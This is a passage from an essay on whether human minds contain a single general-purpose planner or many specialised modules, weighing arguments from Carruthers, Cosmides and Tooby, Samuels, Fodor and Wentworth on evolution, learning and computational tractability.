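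Woodward and Cowie accept that learners need help, but object that the argument does not show what kind. The help need not come from a module stocked with knowledge of a subject. Newborns, for instance, have simple mechanisms below the cortex that turn their attention to roughly face-like patterns, and a reward system that makes looking at such patterns pleasant. These mechanisms could not recognise a particular person, but they ensure that the infant gets a lot of practice with faces, and the practice may gradually build circuits that behave like a face-recognition module. The order in which abilities develop can also help, since grammar is easier to learn for a child who has already sorted out the sounds of the language.

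Even where the argument works, most of what it supports lies outside planning. Hamilton's rule sets how much a brother's welfare should matter, and pregnancy sickness changes which foods a woman can stand. Both affect what a person wants. A woman who cannot face meat can still plan meals without it. In other cases, what is built in is closer to a belief. For example, infants at two and a half months assume that solid objects do not pass through one another. A general planner could use such beliefs without learning them.

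### From the design of bodies to the design of minds

In *The Mind is a System of Modules Shaped by Natural Selection*, Carruthers gives a broader version of the case, one that does not depend on any particular ancestral problem.

1. Evolution usually responds to a recurring problem by adding a special-purpose system to what an organism already has.
2. As a result, different functions in biology generally have different mechanisms. Nobody expects to find one sense organ that does the work of eyes, ears and nose.
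3. The mind has many different functions, such as estimating numbers, predicting collisions and working out what other people think.
4. So we should expect the mind to have many different mechanisms, each of which evolved for its own function.

Woodward and Cowie reject the first premise. They argue that natural selection mostly finds new uses for old parts. Feathers first kept animals warm and only later helped them fly, and the limbs of land animals were first used for swimming. They also point out that functions overlap. To judge how many things are in front of you, you must tell them apart, which requires seeing depth and edges. You also use depth and edges for many other tasks, so it's hard to say whether the number sense is one module or several.

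Carruthers had already allowed for most of this. He expects evolution to have cobbled many modules together from existing resources, and he accepts that modules can share parts and send their results to several other systems. This makes his position more believable, but it weakens the inference from separate functions to separate mechanisms. If mechanisms can share parts, a hundred mental functions might need far fewer than a hundred mechanisms, and one of the shared parts could be a planner.

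Conversely, what looks like one shared mechanism may be a set of copies. *Duplications and domain generality* reports that people's abilities with a given computation are relatively uncorrelated across domains, which is odd if a single mechanism does that computation everywhere. It proposes that evolution duplicates mental mechanisms as it duplicates genes, leaving independent copies in different domains. If this applied to planning, a person would have one planner for routes and another for dealing with people, both following the same procedure. Such a mind would not meet the requirement that one mechanism be shared across subjects, though this might be hard to tell from its behaviour.

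Carruthers also argues from other animals. He claims that animal minds consist of specialised mechanisms and that human minds developed from animal minds by gradual additions. He concludes that human minds consist of specialised mechanisms too.

The evidence for specialisation in animals is impressive. A desert ant that has wandered far in search of food heads home in a straight line, because it keeps track of its distance and direction from the nest. Male mice often kill pups that are not their own. According to Cosmides and Tooby, mating starts a timer in the male's nervous system that counts the days of a normal pregnancy, and he stops killing pups a few days before his own are due.

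But a mind with many specialised mechanisms could also have a general one, and some researchers think mammalian minds do. *Evolution of general intelligence* (2017) finds recent studies of rodents and primates consistent with general intelligence, but calls for further tests of whether the common factor in the animals' scores reflects it. Inferences from animals to people are also doubtful, because a general mechanism may have evolved in the human line. Cosmides and Tooby themselves describe human intelligence as "zoologically unprecedented".

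### A module that plans

Carruthers thinks even insects have beliefs and desires. A desert ant can use the same information about where food is either to carry a piece home or to go back for more. So something must combine what an animal believes with what it wants, and Carruthers sketches a simple module that could do this.

1. The module takes the animal's strongest current desire, P.
2. It searches memory for a belief of the form "if Q, then P", and may prompt other modules to produce one.
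3. It checks whether Q is something the animal knows how to do and whether circumstances allow it now. If so, the animal does Q.
4. If not, it looks for a belief of the form "if R, then Q", and continues in the same way.
5. If the chain grows too long, it gives up and turns to the next strongest desire.

When an animal is thirsty, the module might retrieve the belief that drinking from the stream will end its thirst. The animal cannot drink from where it stands, so the module searches for a way to reach the stream, retrieves the belief that walking uphill leads there, and starts the animal walking.

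Any belief can enter this process, because almost anything might be a means to something the animal wants. Carruthers still calls the mechanism a module because it has almost no database of its own and can do very little with the beliefs it receives. For example, it cannot combine two beliefs with "and".

This module does well against the four requirements. It is a single mechanism that serves every subject the animal has beliefs about, accepts any desire as its goal, and works out the steps itself by reasoning backwards from the goal. Carruthers, who defends massive modularity, has therefore described a small general-purpose planner. His sketch shows that massive modularity, as he understands it, is compatible with a retargetable planner. It is not evidence that people have one, because he offers it only as something "we can imagine" in an animal. He adds that human practical reasoning is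 plainly much less limited, and tries to explain the difference through language, which a later section covers.

### How the meaning of "module" changed

Sperber went furthest in multiplying modules, proposing that they come in all formats and sizes, down to "micromodules the size of a concept". A micromodule might do nothing except draw conclusions from the fact that something is a dog. Sperber recalls that even Tooby, whom he calls an "archmodularist", gently warned him against going too far. People also have concepts of telephones and mortgages, so many of these modules would have to come from learning rather than having evolved for their particular jobs.

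Fodor objected in 2000 that if a module is just any mechanism with its own function, then everything with a box in a psychologist's flow diagram is a module, and the thesis is trivial. Sperber replied that it would not be trivial if each module also had to be a plausible adaptation with its own evolutionary history. This is a real restriction, but it makes the thesis harder to defend. Woodward and Cowie cite a comparison of mammal brains in which the sizes of different structures rise and fall together across species. If selection cannot easily enlarge one region of the cortex without enlarging the others, the mechanisms there may not have had separate histories.

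Ermer and colleagues say that Fodor changed the meaning of "module", which in early AI research was a program organised to perform one function. They consider his list of marks "eccentric". Carruthers starts from everyday usage, in which a hi-fi is modular if you can buy the tape deck without the CD player. Barrett and Kurzban defend functional specialisation by comparing the mind with the body. Skin, the liver and the eye are all specialised, but no list of features captures what they have in common, because the features of each depend on its job. They infer that a mental mechanism can be a module without encapsulation, speed or any of Fodor's other marks.

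This answers critics who reject massive modularity because reasoning is slow or draws on many kinds of information, but it exposes the thesis to another objection. Woodward and Cowie distinguish "thin" modules, which are whatever performs some task, from "thick" ones, which are also encapsulated, able to break down independently and separately evolved. They accuse evolutionary psychologists of collecting evidence for thin modules and then writing as if they had found thick ones.

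In the monkey's visual system, specialised areas can evidently exchange a great deal of information. A well-known map of the macaque brain divides the visual cortex into 32 areas with somewhat different specialities. Researchers have traced 197 connections among them, about 40 per cent of all that are possible, and most appear to run both ways. The areas' different specialities are therefore not enough to establish that they are 32 separate modules.

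The primary visual area is the first part of the cortex to handle signals from the eyes. Attention can change how it processes an image, which seems to show that the area is not encapsulated. Carruthers suggested counting attention as one of its inputs. Woodward and Cowie answered that if any influence on a mechanism can count as an input, every mechanism is encapsulated and the word means nothing. Barrett and Kurzban would probably not be troubled by this objection, since they think the line between an input and an outside influence is unclear.

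Pinker has suggested giving up the word "module", which he called a misleading metaphor in comments published on the website Why Evolution Is True in *Pinker weighs in on the evolutionary psychology is impossible paper* (2020). He said people should think about specialisation instead. He also believed that Fodor had coined "massive modularity" as a term of abuse, but Sperber says he himself proposed the thesis under that name in 1994.

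With the new meaning, massive modularity is still incompatible with a blank slate, and with the idea that one procedure underlies language learning, jealousy, fear of snakes and food choice. But it no longer conflicts with Fodor's main claim about central systems, or with a general planner that evolved to plan.

### Is the debate only about words?

Pietraszewski and Wertz think the debate rests on a confusion between levels of analysis. We can describe a woman as a person who believes, wants and decides things, or we can describe the mechanisms that make her up. When we describe her as a person, we naturally contrast what she decides with what happens in her automatically, as when the Müller-Lyer lines keep looking unequal even though she knows they are equal. When we describe mechanisms, there is no separate decider, because whatever does the deciding must itself have working parts. Someone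 thinking about the whole person may therefore take "the mind is all modules" to mean that people are bundles of reflexes, while someone thinking about mechanisms may take it to mean only that the mind has parts with functions.

Pietraszewski and Wertz describe critics' charge that evolutionary psychologists have shifted the goalposts and now make a banal claim that applies to everything. Egeland's 2024 reply to them still states the hypothesis in the usual way.

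Some of the debate is clearly about the word "module". Fodor can agree with Barrett and Kurzban on every fact about a mechanism that reasons about cheating and still disagree with them about whether to call it a module. But whether the same mechanism plans both a person's shopping and their hiring would still be a factual question if both sides gave up the word. That question is only about mechanisms, so it does not confuse levels. Whether a mind meets the four requirements also doesn't depend on how "module" is defined, because they do not use the word.

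### Improvised solutions

Cosmides and Tooby accept that people can solve new problems. In their 2001 chapter they distinguish "dedicated intelligence", which solves a fixed set of problems, from "improvisational intelligence", which uses temporary or local facts to find new solutions. Bison use dedicated intelligence to recognise good grazing, and they do so in much the same way wherever they live. A !Kung San hunter in southern Africa, however, may tip his arrows with poison from one local species of beetle, which is toxic only as a larva. No one could have evolved a mechanism for making these particular arrows, so the hunter must combine local facts with broader knowledge of animals and projectiles.

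Cosmides and Tooby go on to explain why such a system could pursue almost any goal. Zorro, the masked swordsman of the films, pretends to be a fool. Playing the fool has no value in itself, but it keeps his identity secret, which helps him defeat his enemies. A creature that improvises has to adopt endless intermediate goals like this, so they argue that it will acquire, as a by-product, the ability to pursue "a large body of seemingly arbitrary goal states". They add that improvisation requires explicit representations of goals. A tick can find food without them. It drops from its tree when it smells butyric acid, which mammals give off, and so usually lands on an animal whose blood it can drink.

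This is close to Wentworth's argument about recursion, that even a system with one fixed ultimate goal benefits from a planner that can accept any subgoal. Two founders of evolutionary psychology and an AI alignment researcher give much the same reason to expect changeable goals in a mind that solves new problems. It is one of the better reasons available, and it does not depend on introspection about planning.

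Wentworth infers a single reusable process, whereas Cosmides and Tooby suggest that evolution bundled many dedicated mechanisms together. They propose that it also added a "scope syntax", a set of adaptations that regulate how temporary and local information interacts with the modules. Among other things, these adaptations would stop a person from treating something true only here and now as true everywhere. Cosmides and Tooby offer this as a possible answer to how people improvise, which they regard as a deep puzzle. Their definition of dedicated intelligence does not assume that either a bundle of modules or a single general system does the improvising. Of the four requirements, their account supports a broad class of problems and a changeable goal, but leaves open whether one mechanism is responsible.

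### Two opposite inferences from natural selection

Wentworth and the evolutionary psychologists both appeal to natural selection, but he expects it to favour compact, general mechanisms, while they expect it to favour many specialised ones. They disagree because they make different assumptions about the problems our ancestors faced, the resources needed to store solutions, and the harm done by mistakes.

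Cosmides and Tooby assume that selection can prepare an organism only for problems its ancestors met repeatedly, because natural selection "had no crystal ball". They are right that it could not have given Benito a planner for the purpose of shipping books by Christmas, but the need to solve new problems can itself recur. If the climate kept changing, each generation might have met difficulties that no earlier generation had seen, and those who coped would have left more descendants. Some evolutionary psychologists therefore regard general mechanisms as fallible but powerful tools for reaching evolved goals, such as getting resources, in uncertain and unfamiliar surroundings. A general mechanism might also have evolved, again without foresight, to handle abstract relations that occur in nearly every problem, such as cause and effect.

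Specialised mechanisms can fail when conditions change. Human colour vision compensates for changes in daylight, so a banana looks yellow at noon and at sunset. But under the sodium lamps of many car parks, which give off light unlike any in our evolutionary past, red, green and blue cars all look muddy brown.

Wentworth gives more weight to storage. One procedure that can plan for any goal takes up less room than a separate routine for each. Cosmides and Tooby reply in effect that selection favors what works, whether or not it is simple. But they also say that the resources needed to run a mechanism count against it, and the resources needed to specify one may matter as well. Woodward and Cowie discuss an argument that the human genome, with 30,000 to 70,000 genes by the estimates they used, cannot specify many detailed modules in a brain with about 10<sup>14</sup> connections. They find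 it suggestive but not decisive, because genes can act in very many combinations. Carruthers thinks the argument loses much of its force because he takes a set of learning mechanisms to be innate, not most of the mind's contents.

A limit on genetic storage would in any case favour reusing a design, and many separate mechanisms could share one design. If evolution can duplicate mental mechanisms, twenty copies of a planner might need little more genetic information than one. Wentworth's argument would then explain why people plan in the same way about different subjects, without showing that they use the same planner each time.

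Mistakes do more harm in some problems than in others. A person who has to learn about venomous snakes by being bitten may die before using the lesson, so a built-in wariness is worth having even if it is often mistaken. The case for specialised mechanisms is strongest where mistakes are fatal or, as with toxins in pregnancy, impossible to trace. Planning is less exposed to these dangers, because a person can reject a bad route before setting out. Many plans also get rapid feedback, such as whether a shop was open. These conditions suit a general mechanism better, but only if warnings about dangers such as snakes and spoiled meat come from elsewhere.

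Selection therefore gives fairly good grounds for believing in many specialised sources of desire, fear and basic knowledge, and some grounds for believing in flexible planning that uses them, but it is a poor guide to how many mechanisms do the planning. Woodward and Cowie doubt that anyone can infer a mind's structure from its functions alone, and give memory as an example. By the 1940s, neurophysiologists had concluded that memory was spread over the whole brain. Surgeons then removed much of both temporal lobes from a man known as H.M. to treat his severe epilepsy. He could still recall much of his earlier life and hold new information for a few seconds, but he could no longer form lasting memories. Remembering had seemed to be one function, and only the effects of the operation showed that it depended on several systems.

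## One reasoner drawing on specialised knowledge

One can accept that people are born with a great deal of specialised knowledge but deny that they have specialised mechanisms for reasoning. Samuels (1998), in *Evolutionary Psychology and the Massive Modularity Hypothesis*, developed one such position, which he called the library model. On this view, the mind contains separate bodies of information about subjects such as physical objects and people, like shelves in a library, and the same general mechanisms use whichever is relevant.

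Samuels allows that vision, hearing and language may be modular, so his model covers only central processes such as reasoning and forming beliefs. He points out that a mechanism can be domain-general, in the sense that it is not dedicated to one subject, and still have built-in knowledge of many subjects. Cosmides and Tooby make good arguments against a blank slate, which starts with no such knowledge, but those arguments do not rule out a general reasoner that has it. This applies to their engineering argument too, since a reasoner with specialised knowledge does not treat every problem alike.

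### Facts and programs

The library model depends on a distinction between knowledge and programs. Knowledge, as Samuels uses the word, consists of mental representations that can be true or false, such as the belief that unsupported objects fall. It affects thought only when some mechanism uses it. A program is a set of instructions, which can work well or badly but cannot be true or false. Believers in massive modularity think that central processes run on many specialised programs, whereas Samuels's library contains specialised bodies of knowledge.

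Cosmides and Tooby sometimes compare modules to dedicated minicomputers and sometimes to subroutines in one large program. Samuels notes that these are different claims. A pocket calculator is a specialised machine, but his own computer was a general machine that could run a word processor or Tetris. A mind might likewise have one general processor and still be massively modular in its programs.

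To meet the four requirements, a general-purpose reasoner must therefore use a shared planning procedure, not just shared hardware. Suppose the same brain circuit ran one program for choosing a mate and another for finding the way home. Each program would do its own planning, and the circuit would run both without contributing to the plans, just as a computer chip runs a game program without contributing to its strategy.

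Knowledge also cannot do everything that evolutionary psychologists want from modules. Samuels suggests that a general mechanism could contain innate knowledge of Hamilton's rule, which specifies when helping a relative spreads a person's genes. But a woman could know the rule and not care whether her genes spread. For the rule to affect what she does, she must also want something, and a desire, like a program, is not knowledge, because it is neither true nor false. The library model therefore needs a separate source of desires, as Wentworth's planner does.

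### A falling cup and a friend's order

Suppose a cup is sliding off a café table. A friend at the counter prefers coffee to tea but believes the coffee machine is broken, although you know that someone repaired it this morning. You predict that the cup will hit the floor and that your friend will order tea.

If the library model is right, one process makes both predictions. It applies the fact that unsupported objects fall to the cup, and the fact that people choose what they like best from what they think they can get to your friend, looking up each fact as needed. In a modular mind, one mechanism takes in positions and speeds and works out where objects will go, while another takes in beliefs and desires and works out what people will do, and neither can make the other's kind of prediction. The two minds would make the same predictions, including the same mistakes if the facts in one were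 wrong in the same way as the procedures in the other.

Psychologists often look for modules by finding people who have lost one ability and kept others. Your prediction about the friend is a version of the false-belief task. In the standard version, Sally puts a marble in one place and leaves the room, Anne moves it, and the person taking the test says where Sally will look for it. Most four-year-olds get this right. In the studies Samuels cites, autistic adolescents and adults had considerable difficulty with such tasks, even when their IQs were in the normal range. People with Williams syndrome, a genetic condition, routinely passed them, although their IQs averaged in the 50s and 60s.

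Reasoning about minds appears to be impaired in autism and spared in Williams syndrome. One explanation is that people have a module for this reasoning, which is impaired in the first group but not the second. Samuels replies that a body of knowledge about minds could equally be impaired in one group and spared in the other.

Peter Carruthers gave the best answer to this proposal in comments on a draft of the paper. If one general mechanism does all the reasoning, a low IQ presumably means that this mechanism works badly, so people with Williams syndrome should reason badly about every subject, even when they have the relevant specialised knowledge. But they can say where Sally will look in the false-belief task, so something other than a general mechanism seems to be doing that reasoning.

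Samuels answered that general reasoning in people with Williams syndrome is impaired but not absent. He also cited the psychologist Helen Tager-Flusberg, who found that they fail more demanding tasks about other minds. Success on easy tasks and failure on hard ones might reflect a weakened general reasoner with intact knowledge, a partly damaged module, or an intact module that handles easy tasks and leaves hard ones to general reasoning. Samuels thinks the data do not favour any of the three. He says a module would be "overwhelmingly plausible" if people with Williams syndrome were good at all tasks about minds and could do little else.

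Carruthers also objected that if autistic people only lacked information, teachers should be able to supply it. Samuels replied that the brain may store information about minds in a region of its own, and that if this region is damaged, a person will not retain the lessons. This is a fair defence, but it makes the model harder to test, because a library with a separate region for each subject can break down in much the same ways as a set of modules. Carruthers's other objection was that a general mechanism would search everything people know about minds too slowly to explain how quickly they judge one another. Samuels pointed out that chess players also draw quickly on a great deal of knowledge, and that the brain probably searches many items at once.

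A better test would keep the knowledge the same and look for differences in reasoning. Suppose a man knew what his friend liked and what she believed about the coffee machine, and could explain that people act on their beliefs, yet could not work out what she would order. If he could make equally complicated inferences about cups, missing knowledge would not explain his failure, and the result would be evidence against the library model. A shared process would be more likely if people's reasoning about both subjects broke down at the same level of complexity, and if practice with one improved the other. Interference between the two tasks would be weaker evidence, since separate modules might still compete for attention or memory.

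Two years later, in *Massively modular minds* (2000), Samuels still held that the arguments for massive modularity fail to rule out related accounts, but he called the hypothesis plausible and judged the case against it weak.

### Knowledge that serves many goals

Wentworth's account of planning is close to the library model. In it, a general search process uses specialised rules of thumb, which can serve many goals because they depend more on the environment than on the objective. He argues that people face the same limits whatever they are planning, including the laws of physics, the laws of the land, and their own income, free time and walking speed. A few of these limits usually cause most of the difficulty, so a rule for dealing with one of them is useful for many plans. He adds that distant parts of the world mostly affect each other through a few broad features, so many different goals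 depend on the same features.

Wentworth also separates rules of thumb from stored solutions. Someone who remembers how to get to the station can use that answer when planning a holiday or a job interview. The memory saves work but does not guide the search for a plan. Lucius Bushnaq, a commenter on the post, objected that a stored solution is also a rule of thumb, because in both cases the planner replaces a hard problem with an easier, related one. This disagreement makes little difference to the comparison with Samuels, because one store can hold both kinds of material and one planner can consult it for many purposes.

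The fit is imperfect because Samuels's library contains facts, while "look for a free slot in the calendar first" is an instruction. If the mind stored thousands of such instructions, one set for each subject, it would look more like a collection of specialised programs. Wentworth can avoid this because he thinks relaxing a problem produces many of these instructions. The planner needs to store only the fact that time is short and can work out the instruction from that.

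Samuels's model also lacks the changeable goal that Wentworth's needs. A mechanism that predicts where a cup will fall takes in facts and returns a belief without being given a goal. Samuels also writes of general mechanisms in the plural. The library model shows how one mechanism could be shared across subjects and handle a broad class of problems, but it does not imply that a single mechanism does the planning.

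Wentworth's version predicts that a planner with this kind of knowledge should cope well with a new goal in familiar surroundings and less well with an old goal in unfamiliar ones. Routines tied to particular goals would do badly with a new goal even in familiar surroundings. Benito's jobs fit the first pattern, since most were new to him but all came up in a world he knew. However, a set of modules might have handled them equally well.

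### Learning anything is different from planning anything

Some people who doubt that evolution built specialised reasoners argue that the brain is a general learner. This is easy to confuse with the claim that the brain is a general planner, but a mind could be either without being the other. A learning mechanism uses experience to change what a person knows or can do, often over months or years, while a planning mechanism searches for a way to reach a given goal, perhaps in seconds.

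The boldest version of the first claim is the universal learning hypothesis, which some people who work on AI support. They hold that the brain learns all its significant procedures, including those for planning, language and recognising faces. In their view, the innate parts are the learning machinery, a system of rewards, a rough initial layout and a few simple circuits.

Their favourite evidence is the flexibility of the cortex. In 2000 Sharma and colleagues reported that they had rerouted signals from ferrets' eyes to the part of the brain that normally processes sound. The area developed responses typical of visual cortex, and the animals could see with it, though less well than with normal visual cortex. Blind people who find their way by clicking and listening for echoes rely heavily on areas that process vision in sighted people.

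These findings count against the idea that each brain area comes with detailed circuits for one job. They are less decisive about learning in general, because researchers still disagree about whether the visual areas of blind people take on new functions or perform their old computations on different input. The main functional areas are in roughly the same places in everyone, which supporters of innate modules take as evidence for their view. Defenders of universal learning reply that an area may become visual simply because it is closest to the input from the eyes.

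Even if they are right, general learning could still produce a mind made up of specialised reasoning systems. Suppose a child's brain applies one learning rule everywhere. Over several years, one network is trained on catching balls, another on guessing her parents' moods, and a third on finding her way round the neighbourhood. Each improves by picking up the regularities of its own subject, and by adulthood none can do another's task.

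Margolis and Laurence (2023), in *Making sense of domain specificity*, hold that learned mechanisms can be domain-specific. Expertise in chess takes long practice and most people never acquire it, but it still concerns a single subject. They also count a mechanism for shaking hands as domain-specific. A review of the psychologist Cecilia Heyes's book, *Cecelia Heyes, Cognitive Gadgets*, adds that the usual signs of domain specificity, such as selective deficits and location in a particular part of the brain, do not entail that a mechanism evolved genetically.

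The universal learning hypothesis includes learned specialists. On one version, areas of cortex gradually take on particular tasks, while the basal ganglia, a group of structures deep in the brain, select actions and control the flow of information between areas. If the basal ganglia only select which area works next, they are like the switchboard that the fourth requirement excludes. They would count as a general-purpose reasoner only if they also worked out much of the plan. A general learner might also learn a general method of planning, which would be useful to someone who kept meeting new problems, but separate evidence is needed to show that this happens.

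The philosopher Cameron Buckner defends a more moderate view in *From Deep Learning to Rational Machines* (2023). He argues that people and many animals can reason without innate theories or concepts, because they have general capacities for learning abstract knowledge from experience. He thinks the success of deep learning, in which artificial neural networks learn from large amounts of data, makes this more plausible. He accepts that the mind starts with some structure, since a mind with none would learn as little from experience as a slab of stone.

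Buckner calls his proposal a domain-general modular architecture. *Review of Cameron J. Buckner's From Deep Learning to Rational Machines* describes it as a modest empiricism with several domain-general faculties. Memory and attention, for instance, do different kinds of work, but each applies to every subject. Plato and Aristotle also divided the mind by the kind of work its parts do. According to the podcast Brain Inspired, Buckner hopes that AI systems with the right few faculties could get those faculties to cooperate flexibly.

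In such a mind, a plan for a dinner party might come from memory, imagination and attention working together, with no one faculty doing much of the planning. The mind as a whole could pursue almost any goal and still lack a general-purpose reasoner. If one faculty were a planner, it could meet all four requirements, but the argument that people learn their concepts does not establish that there is such a faculty.

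Buckner proposes testing the dispute by building some AI systems with innate abstract knowledge and others with general capacities to learn it, then comparing how successful and how humanlike they are. If the systems that had to learn did better, that would show that innate theories are unnecessary for the tasks they mastered, but not that children learn without such theories, or whether the systems planned with one mechanism or many.

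### The rationalist answer

Rationalists, in this debate, hold that people start life with specialised equipment for learning about particular subjects. Both rationalists and empiricists accept that something is innate. The philosopher W. V. O. Quine remarked that even the behaviourists willingly relied on many innate mechanisms. The two sides disagree about the contents of what Laurence and Margolis call the acquisition base, the psychological structures that people do not learn and from which all their learning begins. Empiricists think it consists mainly of sensory and motor representations and general ways of learning. Rationalists add abstract concepts and learning mechanisms for particular subjects, as Chomsky did for language.

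In *The Building Blocks of Thought*, Laurence and Margolis (2024) defend the rationalist view for many concepts in many domains. They hold that these concepts are either innate or acquired through rationalist learning mechanisms, so they can agree that children learn a concept but deny that they learn it through a general-purpose mechanism. They give seven arguments that together are meant to show that rationalism is the best explanation. They draw on evidence including early development, other animals, what all human groups have in common, and prepared learning, the tendency to learn some things much more readily than others.

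They also have an answer to the rewired ferrets. Laurence and Margolis (2015), in *Concept Nativism and Neural Plasticity*, deny that the brain's flexibility undermines innate concepts. On this view, even the most striking cases show flexibility within built-in limits, because areas of cortex differ in the computations they perform and in how they learn. An area that can take over one job may be unable to take over another. This is a good reply to anyone who infers from a few successful substitutions that any area could learn anything, though researchers have to find the limits case by case.

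If Laurence and Margolis are right, the universal learning hypothesis is false, but the library model could still be true, because one reasoner could think with all of the innate concepts. Specialised learning mechanisms could also supply the library's knowledge without doing any of the later reasoning. A child might learn about people through one mechanism and about objects through another, then use a single planner both to get a biscuit from a high shelf and to persuade her brother to give her his.

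## Does thinking have to be encapsulated to be computable?

Fodor and the defenders of massive modularity agree that a person knows far more than anyone could check before making a decision, and that an ordinary computing system could handle that much knowledge only if it were encapsulated. Massive modularists conclude that thinking is encapsulated, because they are sure that it is computation. Fodor, who is sure that thinking is not encapsulated, concludes that it is not computation, or at least not the kind that psychologists know how to model.

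If the assumption they share is false, neither conclusion follows. A single reasoner with access to all of a person's beliefs could then be ordinary computing machinery.

### Two arguments from one assumption

Carruthers, in *On Fodor's Problem*, calls this the only argument that supports massive modularity as such. Other evidence, such as young children's early skill in some subjects, suggests at most that the mind contains some modules. The argument turns on tractability. A process is tractable if a person can carry it out with the time and memory they actually have. In the later form that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out, it goes roughly like this:

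1. All mental processes are computations.
2. They must all be tractable.
3. Only an encapsulated system can be tractable.
4. So the mind consists entirely of encapsulated systems.
5. So the mind probably consists entirely of modules.

Fodor's argument starts from how people form beliefs:

1. Belief formation is isotropic and Quinean, so anything a person believes may affect the result.
2. Computation of the familiar kind responds only to the form of individual mental representations.
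3. Such a process could take account of everything only by going through everything, which would take far too long.
4. People do settle what to believe, and often quickly.
5. So they do not do it by computation of the familiar kind.

In the familiar kind of computation, which Alan Turing described, a machine can get from "P and Q" to "P" by responding to the arrangement of the symbols, without any information about what P means. Fodor did as much as anyone to turn this into a theory of the mind. Clarke's *The Mind Almost Works That Way* quotes him calling it "a simply terrific idea", but Fodor complained that it explains only some of what minds do.

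The last step of the modularists' argument is weak even if the rest is sound. Even if every module is encapsulated, an encapsulated system need not be a module with a specialised job, because a general-purpose reasoner could be encapsulated too.

### How fast the numbers grow

Both arguments appeal to the threat of combinatorial explosion, in which a modest increase in the number of items enormously increases the number of combinations. For example, you could use a truth table to check whether your beliefs are consistent, meaning that they could all be true together. The table has a row for every way of making the simple statements in those beliefs true or false, and you look for a row in which all the beliefs come out true. With n simple statements, the table has 2<sup>n</sup> rows, so ten statements need 1,024 rows and a hundred need about 10<sup>30</sup>. A machine that checked a billion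 rows a second would take about 40 trillion years to check the table for a hundred statements.

Looking at beliefs one at a time is much less work. A million beliefs take a million steps, which is slow, but the work grows only in proportion to the number of beliefs. It grows much faster when facts matter only in combination. You can't infer much from a colleague's missing coat, or from the fact that it is four o'clock, unless you also remember that she collects her son at half past four. To be sure of missing nothing, you would have to consider every group of beliefs, and n beliefs form 2<sup>n</sup> groups.

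These numbers rule out only the truth-table method, though, and other methods may be faster. People can notice that they believe a shop is both open and shut without using a truth table. Whether any method could check consistency quickly in every case depends on whether P equals NP, an open question in computer science.

Cognitive scientists often object that rival theories are intractable. Van Rooij (2015), in *How the curse of intractability can be cognitive science's blessing*, argues that nearly all theories of cognition are open to this objection. Supporters of neural networks and of probabilistic models have raised it against logic-based theories, but their own theories can also be intractable, as can theories built on rules of thumb. She counts a theory as intractable if the problem it attributes to the mind is NP-hard. If P and NP differ, as is usually assumed, no method can solve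 every instance of such a problem in polynomial time, meaning within a limit that grows as a fixed power of the input's size, such as its square or cube. Her example is a method that needs 2<sup>n</sup> steps for an input of size n and performs a thousand steps a second, which would take 12 days for an input of size 30 and 35 millennia for one of size 50.

Van Rooij's remedy for an intractable theory is to reconsider which inputs it covers. A theory may correctly describe what people do with the problems they can solve, and be intractable only because it also covers problems that nobody can solve. Restricting the inputs counts against a reasoner that could handle any problem, but much less against a general-purpose reasoner, which has to accept only a broad class of problems and might fail on the hard ones, just as people do.

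### Access without exhaustive search

Carruthers agrees that the modules of thought cannot all be encapsulated in Fodor's strict sense. In *On Fodor's Problem*, he adds that giving a module a fixed procedure is not enough by itself, because the procedure could require the module to consult all of a person's beliefs at once.

In his 2006 book he distinguished narrow-scope from wide-scope encapsulation, a distinction the later debate uses. A system with narrow-scope encapsulation can use only its input and its own store of information, like a child who may order only from the children's menu. A system with wide-scope encapsulation can also draw on information held elsewhere in the mind, but not on all of it, like an adult with £20 who can order any dish in the restaurant but not all of them. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, Fodor would call this second kind of system unencapsulated.

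The modularists' third premise is easier to believe with the weaker notion, but even the weaker notion is stronger than necessary. Samuels had already pointed out in 2005 that tractability requires only that a system not use all the information it has access to, not that any of the information be out of reach. For example, you can find any name in a paper telephone directory of a million names by opening it in the middle, seeing which half the name must be in, and repeating with that half. This takes about 20 steps, so you look at only about 20 entries even though you have access to all of them.

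How far Samuels and Carruthers disagree depends on what "not all of it" means. If it means only that a system cannot use all its information on one occasion, Samuels would accept it, but this is true of any finite reasoner, including a single one that handles every subject. If it means that some information is permanently beyond the system's reach, it is a substantive claim about the structure of the mind, but the need for tractability gives no reason to believe it. The argument does not favour many mechanisms over one on either reading.

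Carruthers concedes part of this in *Simple heuristics meet massive modularity* (2008), which considers research on heuristics, the quick rules of thumb people use to make decisions from little information. For instance, someone asked which of two cities is larger might check clues one at a time, such as whether each city has a university or a top football team, and answer as soon as one clue favours one of the cities. Carruthers accepts that this research undermines one of the main arguments for massive modularity, at least as philosophers usually understand the thesis. He still argues that there is a good notion of a module on which the mind must be massively modular.

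The philosopher Tyler Brooke-Wilson goes further and argues that encapsulation is neither necessary nor sufficient for tractability. The telephone directory shows why it is not necessary. To see why it is not sufficient, imagine a device that plans the shortest round trip through 20 towns using only the distances between them. The device is highly encapsulated, since it uses just 190 distances, but there are about 6 × 10<sup>16</sup> possible trips, and trying every one would take far too long.

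Brooke-Wilson (2023), in *How Is Perception Tractable?*, argues that perception, Fodor's best case for encapsulation, faces much deeper computational difficulties than getting access to information, and that these may make the computation needed for access irrelevant. The example of the 20 towns suggests that planning is similar. The main difficulty in planning is often the number of possible plans, and cutting a planner off from most of what a person knows does little to reduce that number. The path-finding method in Wentworth's example avoids checking every route by using straight-line distance as a guide, not by encapsulation.

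### Searching for what is relevant

Samuels's point leaves open the practical question of how a mind that looks at only 20 of its beliefs can find useful ones. A directory is quick to search because its entries are in alphabetical order, but nobody can arrange a memory in advance by relevance to questions that have not yet come up.

Sperber's answer comes from the theory of relevance he developed with the linguist Deirdre Wilson. On their account, information is more relevant to someone when it yields more worthwhile conclusions in combination with what they already believe, and less relevant when it takes more effort to process. News that the 8.15 train is not running is highly relevant to someone on the way to catch it, because several useful conclusions follow at once. Sperber and Wilson propose that the mind tends to put its effort where it can expect the most benefit for the least work.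 It can start with the information that is easiest to access and stop when the result is good enough, so it does not have to measure the relevance of every belief beforehand.

Sperber uses this to defend massive modularity. He suggests that many modules compete for the brain's limited resources, and that modules get more when their current input is likely to yield worthwhile results. The mind as a whole could then respond to its situation even though no module surveys all of that situation. The proposal answers Fodor's claim that only an exhaustive search could take account of context, but it leaves unexplained how the brain estimates the benefit of work it has not yet done. Past experience might supply such estimates. A single reasoner could use them just as well to decide which memories to look up, so relevance-guided search is compatible with both views of the mind.

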